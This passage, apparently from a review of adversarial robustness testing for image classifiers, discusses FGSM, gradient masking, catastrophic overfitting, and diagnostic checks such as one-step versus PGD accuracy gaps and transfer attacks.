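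Networks trained with multi-step methods need equally careful evaluation. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites evidence of gradient masking in the well-established training method TRADES at some batch sizes, learning rates and penalty strengths.

FGSM is still used in applied work. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses it as the main gradient-based test in a security audit and hardens some of the audited models by training them on FGSM images. The hardened models resist FGSM better, but one would expect this whether they had become robust or had only learned to weaken FGSM. The paper does say that FGSM robustness gives only a partial assessment, and the audit includes other tests.

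### What one-step tests can still reveal

A one-step test takes one gradient computation per image, so researchers can run it throughout training to look for signs of problems that a final AutoAttack score wouldn't explain.

The clearest sign is higher accuracy on perturbed images than on clean ones, which Teymourian and colleagues still use to identify catastrophic overfitting. Some collapsed networks, including one of Gomes's, don't show this sign, so its absence proves little. If a network does show it, perturbations made with random labels can test whether the network is using label information in the perturbations.

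A large gap between one-step and PGD accuracy is another warning sign of collapse, but some gap is normal. The network that Teymourian and colleagues trained with SORA on PathMNIST hadn't collapsed, yet it scored 57.5% under FGSM, 12 points more than under 10-step PGD. In a collapse, the gap grows within about an epoch, and running PGD on a few hundred held-out images after each epoch is enough to detect it.

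Comparing white-box attacks with transferred ones gives a separate check when PGD itself might be failing. *Fluently Lying* (2026) did this for an object detector and found that white-box attacks had a strong effect and transferred perturbations almost none, the opposite of what masked gradients would produce. Athalye and colleagues suggest also trying 100,000 or more random perturbations per image, since these shouldn't find errors that a gradient attack misses.

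When accuracy rises with ε, the longer step has stopped working as an attack. A rise of a point or two is weak evidence of a training failure, because the undefended ImageNet networks also showed a rise of that size. Collapsed networks show much larger swings, like the one Teymourian and colleagues found between 2/255 and 6/255, which a test only near the training budget of 8/255 would have missed.
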